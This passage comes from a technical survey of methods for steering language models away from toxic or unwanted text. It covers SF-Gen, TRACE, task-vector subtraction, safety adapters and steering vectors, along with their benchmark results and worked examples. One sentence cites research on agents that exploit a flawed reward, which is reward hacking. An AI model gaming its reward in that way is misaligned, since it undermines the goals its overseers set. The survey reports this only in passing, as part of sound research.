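It makes the opposite mistake when subjects don't overlap. In the example, 10% of the endings after "I'll" are insults and another 60% are threats, so 70% are unacceptable and the cap should be 0.30 instead of 0.40. The rule in effect treats every bad ending as bad in the worst category. With seven separate subjects at a 10% risk each, 70% of the endings would be bad and the cap would still be 0.90. This probably matters little for Perspective's seven scores, which overlap heavily. It would matter more to an operator who wanted to avoid both threats and the disclosure of home addresses.

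Caps can also be impossible to satisfy. If the only three candidates have caps of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20, the caps add up to 0.90, but the probabilities must add up to 1, so at least one token has to exceed its cap. Rescaling the caps to add up to 1 gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33 and 0.22, which exceed all three caps. The program could look for safer candidates further down the list or abandon the sentence.

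This should be rare with plain caps. SF-Gen samples from the 50 most likely tokens, so the caps on those tokens add up to less than 1 only if the average cap is below 0.02, which would mean that almost any continuation ends badly. RECT's stricter cap, which includes a threshold, reaches that point sooner. Each additional subject can lower the caps but never raise them, so the problem becomes more likely as more subjects apply.

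### Results with seven subjects and with sentiment

Cao and colleagues tested SF-Gen on GPT-2 Large with the 10,000 toxic prompts. The scores for the seven subjects are expected maximums:

| | GPT-2 Large | DExperts | RECT | SF-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Severe toxicity | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Insult | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Profanity | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
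| Identity attack | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Threat | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Sexually explicit | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Perplexity | 25.7 | 42.3 | 52.8 | 48.2 |
| Distinct two-token sequences | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

SF-Gen roughly halved toxicity and came close to RECT on every subject. Perplexity nearly doubled, so the text probably became less fluent, though no less varied.

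The large lead over DExperts on threats is weak evidence for successor features, because the DExperts guides learned from comments labelled as toxic in general, whereas SF-Gen and RECT both had labels for threats. RECT, which uses the same kind of cap, is the better comparison.

Cao and colleagues don't specify whether the SF-Gen column comes from one set of texts with all seven subjects active or from seven sets with one subject each. If all seven were active, SF-Gen's closeness to the seven specialised guides would be a good result for combined control. If only one was active at a time, the table shows only whether one shared network can replace seven separate ones.

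They also tested sentiment, with prompts from OpenWebText. The 2,500 negative prompts were ones that GPT-2 Large had continued negatively 25 times out of 25, and the 2,500 positive prompts were the reverse. The 5,000 neutral prompts had led to 12 or 13 positive continuations. The table gives the percentage of continuations with the requested sentiment:

| Method | Positive, from negative prompts | Positive, from neutral prompts | Negative, from positive prompts | Negative, from neutral prompts |
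|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.0 | 50.0 | 0.9 | 50.0 |
| DExperts | 31.6 | 94.6 | 64.0 | 96.2 |
| RECT | 52.0 | 92.8 | 74.2 | 91.7 |
| SF-Gen | 46.8 | 82.4 | 70.3 | 83.3 |

SF-Gen beat DExperts on prompts with the opposite sentiment but lost to it on neutral ones. Cao and colleagues plausibly attribute this to the form of the condition behind the cap. After a neutral prompt, a typical token leads to a negative ending about half the time, so its cap is around 0.5. Few tokens have a probability that high, so the cap leaves most tokens unchanged unless a threshold makes it stricter. DExperts, by contrast, adjusts every token on which its two guides disagree.

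Their explanation for the gap to RECT is less convincing. They expect SF-Gen to do slightly worse because its rewards must be linear in the features. But Barreto and colleagues point out that this form isn't restrictive in itself, since the reward can be one of the features. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise notes that for a single reward, one can always set φ = r and w = 1. In the sentiment test, Cao and colleagues trained 64 features on two rewards, which is more than enough to represent both. The compression to 32 numbers seems a likelier cause, because it limits how precisely ψ can distinguish contexts. Retraining the ψ network with a wider middle layer would show which explanation is right.

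### Two and three subjects at once

A separate test does make clear which subjects were active. Cao and colleagues chose 500 prompts for which GPT-2 often wrote identity attacks, threats and sexually explicit text, and tried every combination of the three lists of weights:

| Active subjects | Identity attack | Threat | Sexually explicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Attack | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
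| Threat | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| Sexual | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Attack and threat | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.61 |
| Attack and sexual | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Threat and sexual | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| All three | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.34 |

For two of the three pairs, the results support Cao and colleagues' conclusion that pairs of lists control each subject about as well as single lists do. But when threats and sexual content were both active, the threat score rose from 0.18 with a single list to 0.25, and the sexual score rose from 0.33 to 0.45.

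These differences are too large to come from the choice of prompts, because the spread that Cao and colleagues report should produce chance differences of only about 0.02 with 500 prompts. The minimum rule doesn't explain them either, because the caps for a pair are never looser than the caps for either subject alone. Probability taken from threatening tokens could have moved to sexual ones, or the reverse, as it moved from threats to insults in the worked example. But then one would expect some of the damage to remain with all three subjects active, and in that test the scores were 0.13 and 0.34. That one run may also have used a different setting, or the table may contain a mistake. Someone would have to repeat the experiment to find out.

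Apart from this pair, the subjects interfered with each other much less than separately trained prefixes did. The tasks are very different, but this fits the suspicion that bans are easier to combine than requests.

The single lists also affected subjects they were not meant for. Controlling sexual content alone lowered identity attacks from 0.50 to 0.35 and threats from 0.48 to 0.35. This helps an operator who wants to avoid all three, but it is a drawback for the crime novelist, who might want to avoid sexual content and keep the threats.

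### Whether the features cover a new subject

The main promise of SF-Gen is that a developer can add a subject by linear regression. The experiments in the 2023 preprint don't test this, because Cao and colleagues learned the features from seven subjects and then controlled the same seven. In the sentiment test, they did the same with two.

The training objective gives some reason for doubt. The training error depends on the 64 features only through seven weighted sums, one for each subject, so the features could change freely along at least 57 of the 64 dimensions without affecting it. Those dimensions may still hold useful information, since the features come from a language model trained on a great deal of text, but the objective doesn't require them to.

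For the original seven subjects, one could simplify the method by multiplying the seven lists of weights into the output layer in advance, which gives a guide with seven values per token. *VaDar* (2026), a reinforcement-learning method for tasks with several subgoals, has this structure from the start. Its features are the rewards for the subgoals, so its successor features are the Q-values for each subgoal.

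A seven-output guide of this kind would share one network among the subjects, as SF-Gen does, and a program could still switch each subject on and off during generation. With the same compression to 32 numbers, its final layer would have about 11 million parameters, compared with SF-Gen's 103 million. So SF-Gen's savings over seven RECT guides come mostly from sharing a network, which doesn't require successor features. Its additional 92 million parameters are worthwhile only if they help with an eighth subject.

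Successor features have worked on new tasks elsewhere, but under easier conditions. Barreto and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to reach four targets and tested it on eight others. The arm got better at reaching those eight without practising on them. But the researchers had chosen features that measured the distance to all 12 targets, including the eight used for testing.

Their other experiment is closer to SF-Gen because the features were learned. An agent moved through four rooms and collected three classes of objects, whose rewards changed at random for each of 250 tasks. The agent learned its features from the first 20 tasks, and its average return was more than double that of an earlier method that reused old policies. A later paper, *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2018),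 reported very good policies on unseen tasks almost immediately. In the four-room experiment, four features were enough to describe every possible task, and 20 random tasks were plenty to learn them from. But nobody knows how many features it would take to describe every kind of harmful text, and seven overlapping subjects are a small sample from which to learn them.

The method can't control a subject that its features don't capture. In the worked example, a friendly sentence that encourages someone to harm themselves has the features (0, 0), because it is neither hostile nor a threat. A soup recipe has the same features, so no list of weights can give the sentence a reward of −1 and the recipe a reward of 0. *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (2025) describes the procedure as projecting the new reward onto the existing features. This projection loses any part of the reward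 that the features can't express.

The regression returns 64 weights even when the features don't cover the subject, but a developer can check the weights before using them. If φᵀw fails to predict the labels of finished texts held out of the regression, the features don't cover the subject. If it predicts them well, the remaining risk is that ψ forecasts the relevant features badly, because training φ didn't require those features to be precise. A direct test would learn φ from six of Perspective's subjects, fit the seventh by regression and compare the result with a RECT guide trained for the seventh. Profanity would probably pass because it closely follows general toxicity, but sexual content or threats would be a harder test.

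The simplest way to broaden the features is to train them on more subjects, including harmless ones such as topics and styles, since 64 features could represent up to 64 independent subjects. Another way comes from *deep successor reinforcement learning*, a 2016 method that *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* describes. Its features must predict the reward and also let a second network reconstruct the state. Sixty-four numbers could never reproduce a whole sentence, but a weaker version of this requirement might preserve its topic and intent. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* classes successor features as reward-free because ψ is trained without a reward. SF-Gen is reward-free only in its second stage, because its features come from labelled subjects.

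Broader features would not help enforce a rule about combinations. Suppose an operator accepts swearing and accepts insults, but not an insult that contains swearing. If half of a token's endings contain both and the other half neither, the average features are (0.5, 0.5), and the operator would reject half of the endings. If half contain only an insult and the other half only swearing, the averages are the same, but the operator would accept all of them. *Successor Feature Representations* (Reinke and Alameda-Pineda, 2023) learns how probable different feature lists are instead of their average, so the reward can be any function of the features. For text, a developer could also add a feature for the combination, but would have to train φ and ψ again.

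These extensions come from general reinforcement learning. As of October 2026, SF-Gen seems to have had little direct follow-up in text generation, though researchers still use successor features and the related linear rewards for other problems. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), for example, draws on them to study agents that exploit a flawed reward.

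### The futures of one model

The other limit is that ψ describes what happens if the base model keeps writing as usual, so ψ becomes out of date when that behaviour changes. *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that the agent's policy and environment together determine which sequences of states the features describe. A language model's policy can change through fine-tuning, a new system prompt or a different sampling rule.

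Steering also changes the model's likely futures. Once SF-Gen is capping threats, the model is less likely to write one than ψ predicts, so the caps are stricter than necessary. For a subject that isn't being controlled, such as insults, ψ may predict too low a probability, because some of the probability taken from threats can go to insults.

Barreto and colleagues handle changes in behaviour by storing successor features for several policies. When a new task arrives, the agent computes the value of each action under every stored policy and picks the action with the highest value. They prove that this method, *generalized policy improvement*, does at least as well as the best stored policy, apart from estimation errors. They also bound how far it can fall short of the optimum, based on how close the new reward weights are to those of a task the agent has already learned. Both guarantees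 contain the factor 2/(1 − γ), which is undefined when γ is 1, as it is in SF-Gen, so neither applies to SF-Gen as stated.

SF-Gen only lowers some of the base model's probabilities and doesn't search for the best way to avoid a subject, so it stores successor features for just one policy, the base model. *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* considers policies that have to stay close to a reference policy, and it also computes successor features for the reference alone. If the steered model stays close to the base model, the stored forecasts should remain roughly right. The doubled perplexity suggests that it doesn't always stay very close.

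In practice, some mismatch seems tolerable. Cao and colleagues also applied SF-Gen to GPT4All-J, a six-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions. Expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.69 to 0.34, about as much as with GPT-2 Large. They chose this model because it shares GPT-2's vocabulary, which suggests that they reused their existing guide. As with RECT, a base model with a different vocabulary would need a new guide.

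## Computing likely futures with a hidden Markov model

SF-Gen's network learns in advance which 64 features of a text to forecast, so it can't control a subject that those features miss. TRACE, Weng and colleagues' method, doesn't choose features in advance. It approximates the base model with a much simpler one, a *hidden Markov model*, and sums exactly over all of that model's continuations. The sum can include any classifier of a suitable form, even one that a developer trains after fitting the Markov model.

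### Hidden Markov models

A hidden Markov model writes text by moving between a fixed number of *states*. At each step, it moves to a new state at random, according to a table of transition probabilities, and then draws a token from that state's own distribution over the vocabulary. The states are hidden because only the tokens appear in the text. For tokens x₁ to xₙ and states z₁ to zₙ, the probability is

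p(x, z) = p(z₁) p(x₁|z₁) × p(z₂|z₁) p(x₂|z₂) × … × p(zₙ|zₙ₋₁) p(xₙ|zₙ)

The states' meanings emerge from training rather than being assigned by anyone, and some are easy to recognise afterwards. *The Pitfalls of Maximum Likelihood Training of TPMs for Controllable Language Generation* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues) reports that in TRACE's model of GPT-2 Large, one state mostly produces recipe text and another produces capital initials.

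TRACE's model has 4,096 states. Its tables hold about 223 million numbers, nearly all of them token probabilities, so the model is about as large as SF-Gen's network. Weng and colleagues sampled 10 million passages from GPT-2 Large without a prompt, then fitted the tables to them with expectation–maximization, which alternates between estimating which states produced each passage and adjusting the tables to match. On one graphics processor, sampling took about 18 of the 20 hours of preparation. Sampling and fitting use no labels, so they don't depend on the subject of control.

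The Markov model would generate very poor text, because the text so far affects the next token only through the current state. TRACE therefore uses the base model to generate text. The Markov model's simplicity makes forecasting easier, because all texts that have reached the same state have the same likely futures. The program therefore needs one forecast per state instead of one per text.

### One weight per token

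The classifier has to be simple too. A neural network judges a finished text as a whole, so the program would have to run it on every possible continuation. TRACE instead uses a classifier that multiplies one weight per token:

p(subject | finished text) = w(x₁) × w(x₂) × … × w(xₙ)

Each weight lies between 0 and 1. For non-toxicity, a harmless word should have a weight near 1 and a slur a weight near 0. The logarithm of the product is a sum, so fitting the weights amounts to a regression on how often each token occurs. Training minimises

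Σ over texts of (log of the labelled score − Σ log w(xᵢ))²

Taking logarithms gives errors on toxic texts more weight. If the classifier predicts 0.5, the squared error is 2.6 when the correct non-toxicity score is 0.1, but 0.35 when it is 0.9. Toxic texts are rare, so an ordinary loss might give them too little weight.

### The backward and forward passes

Before generation starts, the program works backward from the end of the text. Let Bₜ(z) be the expected product of the weights of all tokens after position t, given that the model is in state z at that position. After the last token there is nothing left to multiply, so B is 1. For earlier positions,

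Bₜ(z) = Σ over next states z′ of p(z′|z) × (average weight of a token from z′) × Bₜ₊₁(z′)

A program can fill in this table for a 20-token continuation with about 540 million multiplications, fewer than GPT-2 Large uses to produce one token. The table covers all of the roughly 10^94 possible continuations, and the program can reuse it for every prompt.

During generation, the program keeps track of how likely each state is, given the text so far. For every candidate token, it updates these probabilities:

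p(z | text with the token) ∝ p(token | z) × Σ over previous states z″ of p(z | z″) × p(z″ | text so far)

It then combines the two passes into the expected attribute probability:

p(subject | text with the token) = (product of the weights so far) × Σ over z of p(z | text with the token) × Bₜ(z)

The product of the weights so far includes the candidate's own weight. Finally, the program multiplies the base model's probability for each candidate by this number, rescales the results and draws a token.

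### An example with two states

Suppose that the Markov model has only two states, "calm" and "hostile", and a vocabulary of four tokens. All the numbers are invented.

| State | Next state is calm | Next state is hostile | gladly | finally | help | hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 90% | 10% | 40% | 10% | 50% | 0% |
| Hostile | 10% | 90% | 10% | 40% | 10% | 40% |

The text so far is "I will". The base model assigns the next token a 40% probability of being "gladly" and a 60% probability of being "finally". One more token will follow after that. The operator wants to avoid threats, so "hurt" has a weight of 0.1 and the other tokens have a weight of 1.

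The backward pass starts with the last token. If it comes from the calm state, its average weight is 1. If it comes from the hostile state, the average is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64. One position earlier, the model may still change state:

B(calm) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.64 = 0.964

B(hostile) = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.64 = 0.676

For the forward pass, suppose that the two states are equally likely after "I will". They are then also equally likely to produce the next token, because the transition table is symmetrical. The calm state produces "gladly" four times as often as the hostile state does, so after "gladly" the model is in the calm state with a probability of 80%. After "finally", that probability is 20%. The expected attribute probabilities are

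gladly: 0.8 × 0.964 + 0.2 × 0.676 = 0.906

finally: 0.2 × 0.964 + 0.8 × 0.676 = 0.734

Multiplying by the base probabilities and rescaling raises "gladly" from 40% to 45%. Neither word is threatening, but "finally" is more likely to lead to a threat.

Now suppose the operator runs a complaints service and wants the model to stop promising help. The weight of "help" is now 0.1, and the weight of "hurt" goes back to 1. The last token's average weight becomes 0.55 from the calm state and 0.91 from the hostile state, so B is 0.586 for calm and 0.874 for hostile.

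| Next token | Base probability | Forecast: no threat | New probability | Forecast: no promise | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gladly | 40% | 0.906 | 45% | 0.644 | 34% |
| finally | 60% | 0.734 | 55% | 0.816 | 66% |

The preference has reversed, but only the weights and the two values of B have changed. The transition table, the token table and the forward pass are the same as before. The subject of control changed from hostility to promises, and nobody had to anticipate promises when fitting the Markov model.

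The computation that Weng and colleagues call exact is exact for the Markov model's continuations, which only approximate the base model's. TRACE therefore has two sources of error, the Markov model and the per-token classifier, but unlike FUDGE or RECT, it adds no further error in estimating the sum.

### Detoxification and sharpened scores

Control was mild in the example and also in practice when Weng and colleagues trained the classifier directly on Perspective's scores. Expected maximum toxicity fell only from 0.385 to 0.353. This is partly due to the target itself. If the classifier converts a toxicity score of 0.6 to a 40% probability that the text is acceptable, even perfect conditional sampling leaves that text with 40% of its relative weight.

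They therefore sharpen the scores before training:

new score = σ(b × ln(p/(1 − p)) + c)

Here p is the original non-toxicity score and σ converts log-odds to a probability. With the published toxicity settings, b = 10 and c = 3, a score of 0.9 becomes almost exactly 1, 0.5 becomes 0.95, and 0.2 becomes 0.00002. To match a score that low, the classifier has to give some of the text's tokens very low weights. The program can also sharpen the forecasts during generation, so an operator can adjust the strength of control without retraining anything.

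Weng and colleagues compare these versions on GPT-2 Large. The table also includes Gemma-2B, which they tested on 1,000 prompts instead of 10,000:

| | Expected maximum toxicity | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity | Distinct two-token sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.385 | 25.4% | 25.6 | 0.87 |
| TRACE, original scores | 0.353 | 19.6% | 25.4 | 0.87 |
| TRACE, sharpened in training | 0.187 | 2.6% | 27.5 | 0.87 |
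| TRACE, sharpened in training and generation | 0.163 | 1.6% | 29.8 | 0.85 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.359 | 23% | 15.8 | 0.86 |
| TRACE on Gemma-2B | 0.189 | 2% | 17.7 | 0.86 |

TRACE halved toxicity with little loss of fluency and almost none of variety. Entropy, which fell sharply with DPO, held steady at 52.5.

Weng and colleagues' claim to the best detoxification results to date is harder to support, because most of the competing scores predate Perspective's changes. TRACE's best version reduced toxicity by 58% relative to the baseline of its own time, about the same as PPO and slightly less than Quark. Its advantage over those two is that it can change the subject of control.

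The TRACE paper also concludes from its method's lead over GeDi and FUDGE that an exact sum with a crude classifier can beat an approximate sum with a better one. That may be true, but the exact sum reduced toxicity by only 8% before the scores were sharpened. A fairer test would sharpen the training labels for FUDGE's classifier in the same way.

### Seventy-six characters

Fitting a classifier took about three seconds for each of the 76 role-play characters and up to ten for subjects with more data. Weng and colleagues report that generation takes 1.2 times as long as with the base model in the conference version of their paper, and 1.1 times as long in their preprint.

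The speed is impressive, but the quality of the imitations is less clear. Weng and colleagues had no independent measure of quality, so they scored each text with the same classifier that had steered it. For most characters, TRACE scored higher than a written instruction to play the role. But TRACE raises the probability of words that its classifier scores highly, so it would probably do well even if the imitation were poor. The instruction is also a weak baseline, because GPT-2 Large was never trained to follow instructions.

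The published Gemma-2B examples suggest that TRACE imitates vocabulary more than voice. When asked to play Thor and define freedom, the model mentioned Odin and a mighty Norse god but talked about Loki in the third person instead of answering as Thor. The Lincoln answer listed several kinds of freedom without sounding much like Lincoln.

### Two subjects at once

To combine subjects, Weng and colleagues assume that the classifiers' judgments are independent given the finished text, so that

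p(both subjects | text) = p(subject 1 | text) × p(subject 2 | text)

Because each classifier has one weight per token, the program can combine classifiers by multiplying their weights for each token. It can then run one backward pass with the combined weights, which takes no longer than a pass for a single subject.

With ideal classifiers, which give every unacceptable text 0 and every other text 1, the combined pass would avoid the error in SF-Gen's minimum rule. In the SF-Gen example, 10% of the endings for "I'll" are insults and a separate 60% are threats. The combined pass would correctly forecast 30% acceptable endings, while the minimum rule gives 40%. If the same half of the endings were both insulting and toxic, both methods would give 50%.

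Real classifiers give intermediate scores, so combining the weights for overlapping subjects counts the same word twice, as using separate guides does. If "idiot" has a weight of 0.1 for insults and 0.1 for toxicity, its combined weight is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

Weng and colleagues also describe a second procedure, which multiplies the *forecasts* for the two subjects at each step. They present it as equivalent to the first, but the expected value of a product usually differs from the product of the expected values. In the two cases above, multiplying the forecasts would give 36% and 25%. They seem to have used this procedure in at least part of their experiment, because in some runs they sharpened the forecast for only one subject.

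That experiment asked GPT-2 Large for text that was both non-toxic and political, on 7,500 prompts. A separate classifier rated how political the text was:

| Control | Expected maximum toxicity | Political score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.386 | 0.169 | 25.7 |
| Non-toxic | 0.186 | 0.168 | 27.3 |
| Political | 0.379 | 0.333 | 29.3 |
| Both | 0.190 | 0.344 | 29.7 |
| Both, with the political forecast sharpened | 0.187 | 0.516 | 32.8 |

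The two controls barely interfered with each other, unlike the separately trained prefixes for sentiment and cuisine. But this was a fairly easy pair, since Weng and colleagues found no significant relationship between political content and toxicity in this dataset. Nobody has published a test of TRACE with three or more subjects, or with overlapping ones such as insults and threats.

### What single words miss

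The classifier ignores word order. It gives "He is not stupid, he is kind" and "He is not kind, he is stupid" the same score because they contain the same tokens. The weight for "not" doesn't distinguish them, since it has the same effect wherever the word appears. Sentences that quote an insult to condemn it cause a similar problem, because they still contain the insulting word.

Weng and colleagues measured how much this worsens predictions by comparing their per-token classifier with a neural one. On toxicity, cross-entropy, which is lower when predictions match the labels better, was 0.386 for the per-token classifier and 0.007 for the neural one. If every label were yes or no, those values would correspond to giving the right answer a typical probability of about 68% and 99%. On politics the absolute gap was much smaller, 0.0064 against 0.0003, probably because a few words such as "senator"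 are often enough to identify the topic.

So the quality of control is likely to vary by subject. TRACE should work well for profanity, which consists of particular words. Encouragement of self-harm can consist entirely of ordinary words, in which case no set of weights could separate it from harmless advice. TRACE would still produce weights within seconds, so its weights need the same check on held-out texts as SF-Gen's.

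Another concern is that minority groups' names are over-represented in toxic examples. A neural classifier can at least learn that "Muslim" is harmless in most sentences, but a per-token classifier must use the same weight for the word in every sentence. If that weight were too low, TRACE's average perplexity would hardly show the damage, and detecting it would require a test like Xu and colleagues'.

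### How much a state can remember

The Markov model also loses context. *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by TRACE's first author, gives the example "they fired the coach after just one", where the next word is likely to be "season" or "game". Replacing "coach" with "employee" should change which words are likely, but it barely changed the Markov model's predictions.

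Adding states would improve the forecast only slowly. The forecast depends on the text so far only through the current state, and a choice among 4,096 states carries at most 12 bits. Doubling the number of states raises that limit by one bit. Yidou-Weng and colleagues also tried 16,384 states with compressed tables, but this model predicted text no better than a 1,024-state model that needed similar computation.

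The paper's own method, LTLA, chooses the state more carefully, using the detailed representation of the text that the base model already computes at each step. A small added layer turns that representation into a probability for each hidden state, and the Markov model forecasts from there. Because the transition and token tables stay fixed, the program can still prepare the backward table in advance. The 12-bit limit remains, but LTLA makes better use of those bits. Its next-token predictions had 60% lower perplexity than an ordinary Markov model's, and the gains were smaller for tokens further ahead.

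Expected maximum toxicity was only slightly lower with LTLA (0.152) than with TRACE (0.163), and generation took 1.14 times as long as with the base model. The difference in toxicity may not come from the better choice of state, because Yidou-Weng and colleagues fitted LTLA to continuations of RealToxicityPrompts, whereas the TRACE score comes from a Markov model fitted to text written without prompts. LTLA also keeps the per-token classifier, which may now be the main obstacle to further improvement. LTLA still worked on longer texts. With 1,000-token continuations, it reduced expected maximum toxicity from 0.369 to 0.156 while forecasting only 128 tokens ahead.

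Like SF-Gen's forecasts, a Markov model describes one base model, so each new base model requires a new Markov model. Most of the compute goes to sampling passages from the base model, which takes longer for larger models. If the time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, sampling 10 million passages from a model as large as GPT-3 would take almost six months on one processor. A developer might not need that many. Toxicity was 0.195 with one million passages from Gemma-2B and 0.189 with ten million.

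### When strong control breaks the text

To test stronger control, Liu, Zhao and colleagues took the Markov model that Weng and colleagues had released and multiplied the log-odds of its forecasts by up to 5. Mean perplexity rose from 36.7 to 206.6, and 6.45% of outputs had three words or fewer.

They trace many of these failures to states that the Markov model rarely leaves. One of these states produces the end-of-text token forever. Its forecast for non-toxicity is 1, while the average over all states is 0.07. The average is low because the forecast multiplies a weight for each token, not because GPT-2 usually writes toxic text. If each of 32 tokens has a weight of 0.92, the product is 0.07. Only a text that has ended avoids further multiplication, so stopping early looks much safer than continuing, and stronger control exaggerates the difference.

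Ordinary fitting makes the sampled passages as probable as possible under the Markov model, but it doesn't penalise the model for giving a passage more probability than GPT-2 does. As a remedy, Liu, Zhao and colleagues trained the model to match the probability that GPT-2 assigns to each passage. In another version, they fine-tuned the released model so that GPT-2 would assign its output high probability. With the log-odds tripled, both versions kept perplexity below 28, and fewer than 0.5% of outputs had three words or fewer.

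A much smaller model may be enough. One with 256 states reached a toxicity of 0.150 and a perplexity of 26.5, better on both measures than the released 4,096-state model at ordinary strength. Its tables would hold about 13 million numbers instead of 223 million. This suggests that the number of states matters less for detoxification than the coach example might suggest. Because its classifier looks only at single words, TRACE may be unable to use more than a rough forecast of the coming vocabulary.

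### Rules that depend on word order

Weng and colleagues suggest replacing the per-token weights with richer classifiers that still allow an exact sum. The two follow-ups improve the Markov model but keep the weights. Other researchers have combined Markov models with conditions that depend on order, but these conditions are strict rules rather than learned subjects.

Such a rule can take the form of a *finite automaton*, a small machine that reads the text one token at a time and updates its state. For example, the state could record whether the text is inside quotation marks. The backward pass then needs an entry for each pair of a hidden state and an automaton state. *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) uses a similar construction for nested structures, which require an automaton with a stack, and sums over how long each element stays on the stack.

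The exact method requires an automaton that is in only one state at a time, and some short rules need an enormous number of states in that form. *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (Sun and Meel, 2026) allows automata that can be in several states at once, which are often far smaller. But the same continuation may then satisfy the rule by several routes, and adding up the routes would count it more than once. Sun and Meel therefore sample continuations from the Markov model and count each one by a single designated route. This gives an estimate instead of an exact sum, but they prove that it stays within a chosen margin of the Markov model's true value with a chosen confidence.

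In principle, a developer could combine the two approaches by letting each token's weight depend on the automaton's state. "Stupid" could then have a different weight after "not" or inside quotation marks. The backward pass would still be exact, but its table would grow with every distinction the automaton makes. Someone would also have to decide which distinctions matter for each subject.

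## Combining separately prepared parts at run time

SF-Gen and TRACE use one forecast of the base model's text for all subjects. Other methods prepare a separate part for each subject and join the parts when a user needs them. A part can be a change to the model's weights, a vector, a second language model, a collection of examples or a scorer. Switching between existing parts usually requires no retraining, and papers often advertise these methods as needing none, but making a part for a new subject may still require training. Running several parts at once may also slow generation. The amount of training and the slowdown both depend on whether the parts join in the weights, the hidden states, the next-token probabilities or the choice between whole candidate passages.

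### Subtracting a toxic model's weights

Fine-tuning changes each of a model's weights by some amount. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, store these changes as a *task vector*:

τ = θ_tuned − θ_base

Here θ is the full list of weights. Adding τ to the base weights gives back the fine-tuned model. To weaken a behaviour, a developer fine-tunes a copy of the model to show more of it, then subtracts the change from the original. For k unwanted subjects, the rule is

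θ_new = θ_base − λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ_k)

The number λ sets the strength, and the developer chooses it by testing several values on held-out data.

Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on online comments with toxicity scores above 0.8 and subtracted the resulting vector. They then scored 1,000 texts from each model with Detoxify. Perplexity in this table measures how well each model predicts Wikipedia articles, not how fluent its own text is:

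| Model | Toxic texts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Trained to make toxic comments less likely | 0% | over 10 billion |
| GPT-2 Large minus the toxic task vector | 0.8% | 16.9 |

Subtracting a toxic model worked better than training on clean text. Similarly, the anti-expert in DExperts mattered more than the expert. Training directly against toxic comments removed toxic text only because it destroyed the model's ability to predict language.

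The edited model runs as fast as the original, however many vectors the developer subtracts. Seven training runs are enough to produce all 127 combinations of seven subjects, because the vectors can be added together. However, each vector takes as much storage as the model, and everyone who uses an edited copy gets the same edit, so an operator who wants different edits for a novelist and a ten-year-old at the same time needs two copies in memory.

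It is less clear that the sums work for overlapping harms. Ilharco and colleagues tested larger sums on image classification. One model with eight task vectors kept 91.2% of the accuracy of eight specialised models, on average. The eight vectors were almost perpendicular to each other, so they hardly interfered, but vectors for similar tasks, such as two kinds of digit recognition, were less so. Insults and threats probably resemble each other more than most of those tasks did. Suppose that their vectors share a part c, which might include the general style of online comments:

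τ_insult + τ_threat = (c + u₁) + (c + u₂) = 2c + u₁ + u₂

The developer then subtracts the shared part twice. With seven such vectors, the developer would subtract it seven times. Reducing λ to one seventh would correct this, but would also reduce each subject's own part to a seventh of its strength.

Subtracting even a single task vector can damage a model's other abilities. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) reports that on Llama-2-7B, plain task vectors could not reduce toxicity effectively without harming reasoning and general knowledge. Ilharco and colleagues checked their toxicity edit only against Wikipedia text, so they could have missed this kind of damage. The 2025 paper proposes comparing the toxic vector with those of seven unrelated fine-tuned models, including one trained on physics books, then removing what they share and subtracting only the remainder.

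Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGene*, use weight changes for a different problem, in which the subject stays the same but the base model changes. Fine-tuning a model on an ordinary task can weaken its earlier safety training. Wang and colleagues deliberately weaken a safe model and train a small adapter that restores its behaviour. They keep the adapter's changes in the layers that respond most to harmful requests, and attach these to later fine-tuned versions:

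change to layer ℓ = α_ℓ × stored safety change for layer ℓ

For each new version, they adjust only the numbers α_ℓ, one per layer, on a few examples. Across five models and four tasks, fine-tuning raised the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer by 7.7 percentage points, and the adapter then lowered it by 11.5 points. The reduction for Llama-3-8B was smaller, between 2.8 and 7.7 points. SF-Gen and TRACE must learn a new forecast when the base model changes, whereas this adapter needs only new values of α_ℓ. However, it covers harmful requests as a whole, and a new subject would need a new adapter.

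### Adding vectors to hidden states

A *steering vector* changes the model's hidden states during generation and leaves its weights alone. The simplest kind needs only two averages. A developer runs texts with and without the subject through the model and subtracts one average hidden state from the other:

v = average hidden state with the subject − average hidden state without it

During generation, the program adds a multiple of v to the hidden state at one layer. A negative multiple steers away from the subject. For k subjects, the rule is

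h′ = h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + α_k v_k

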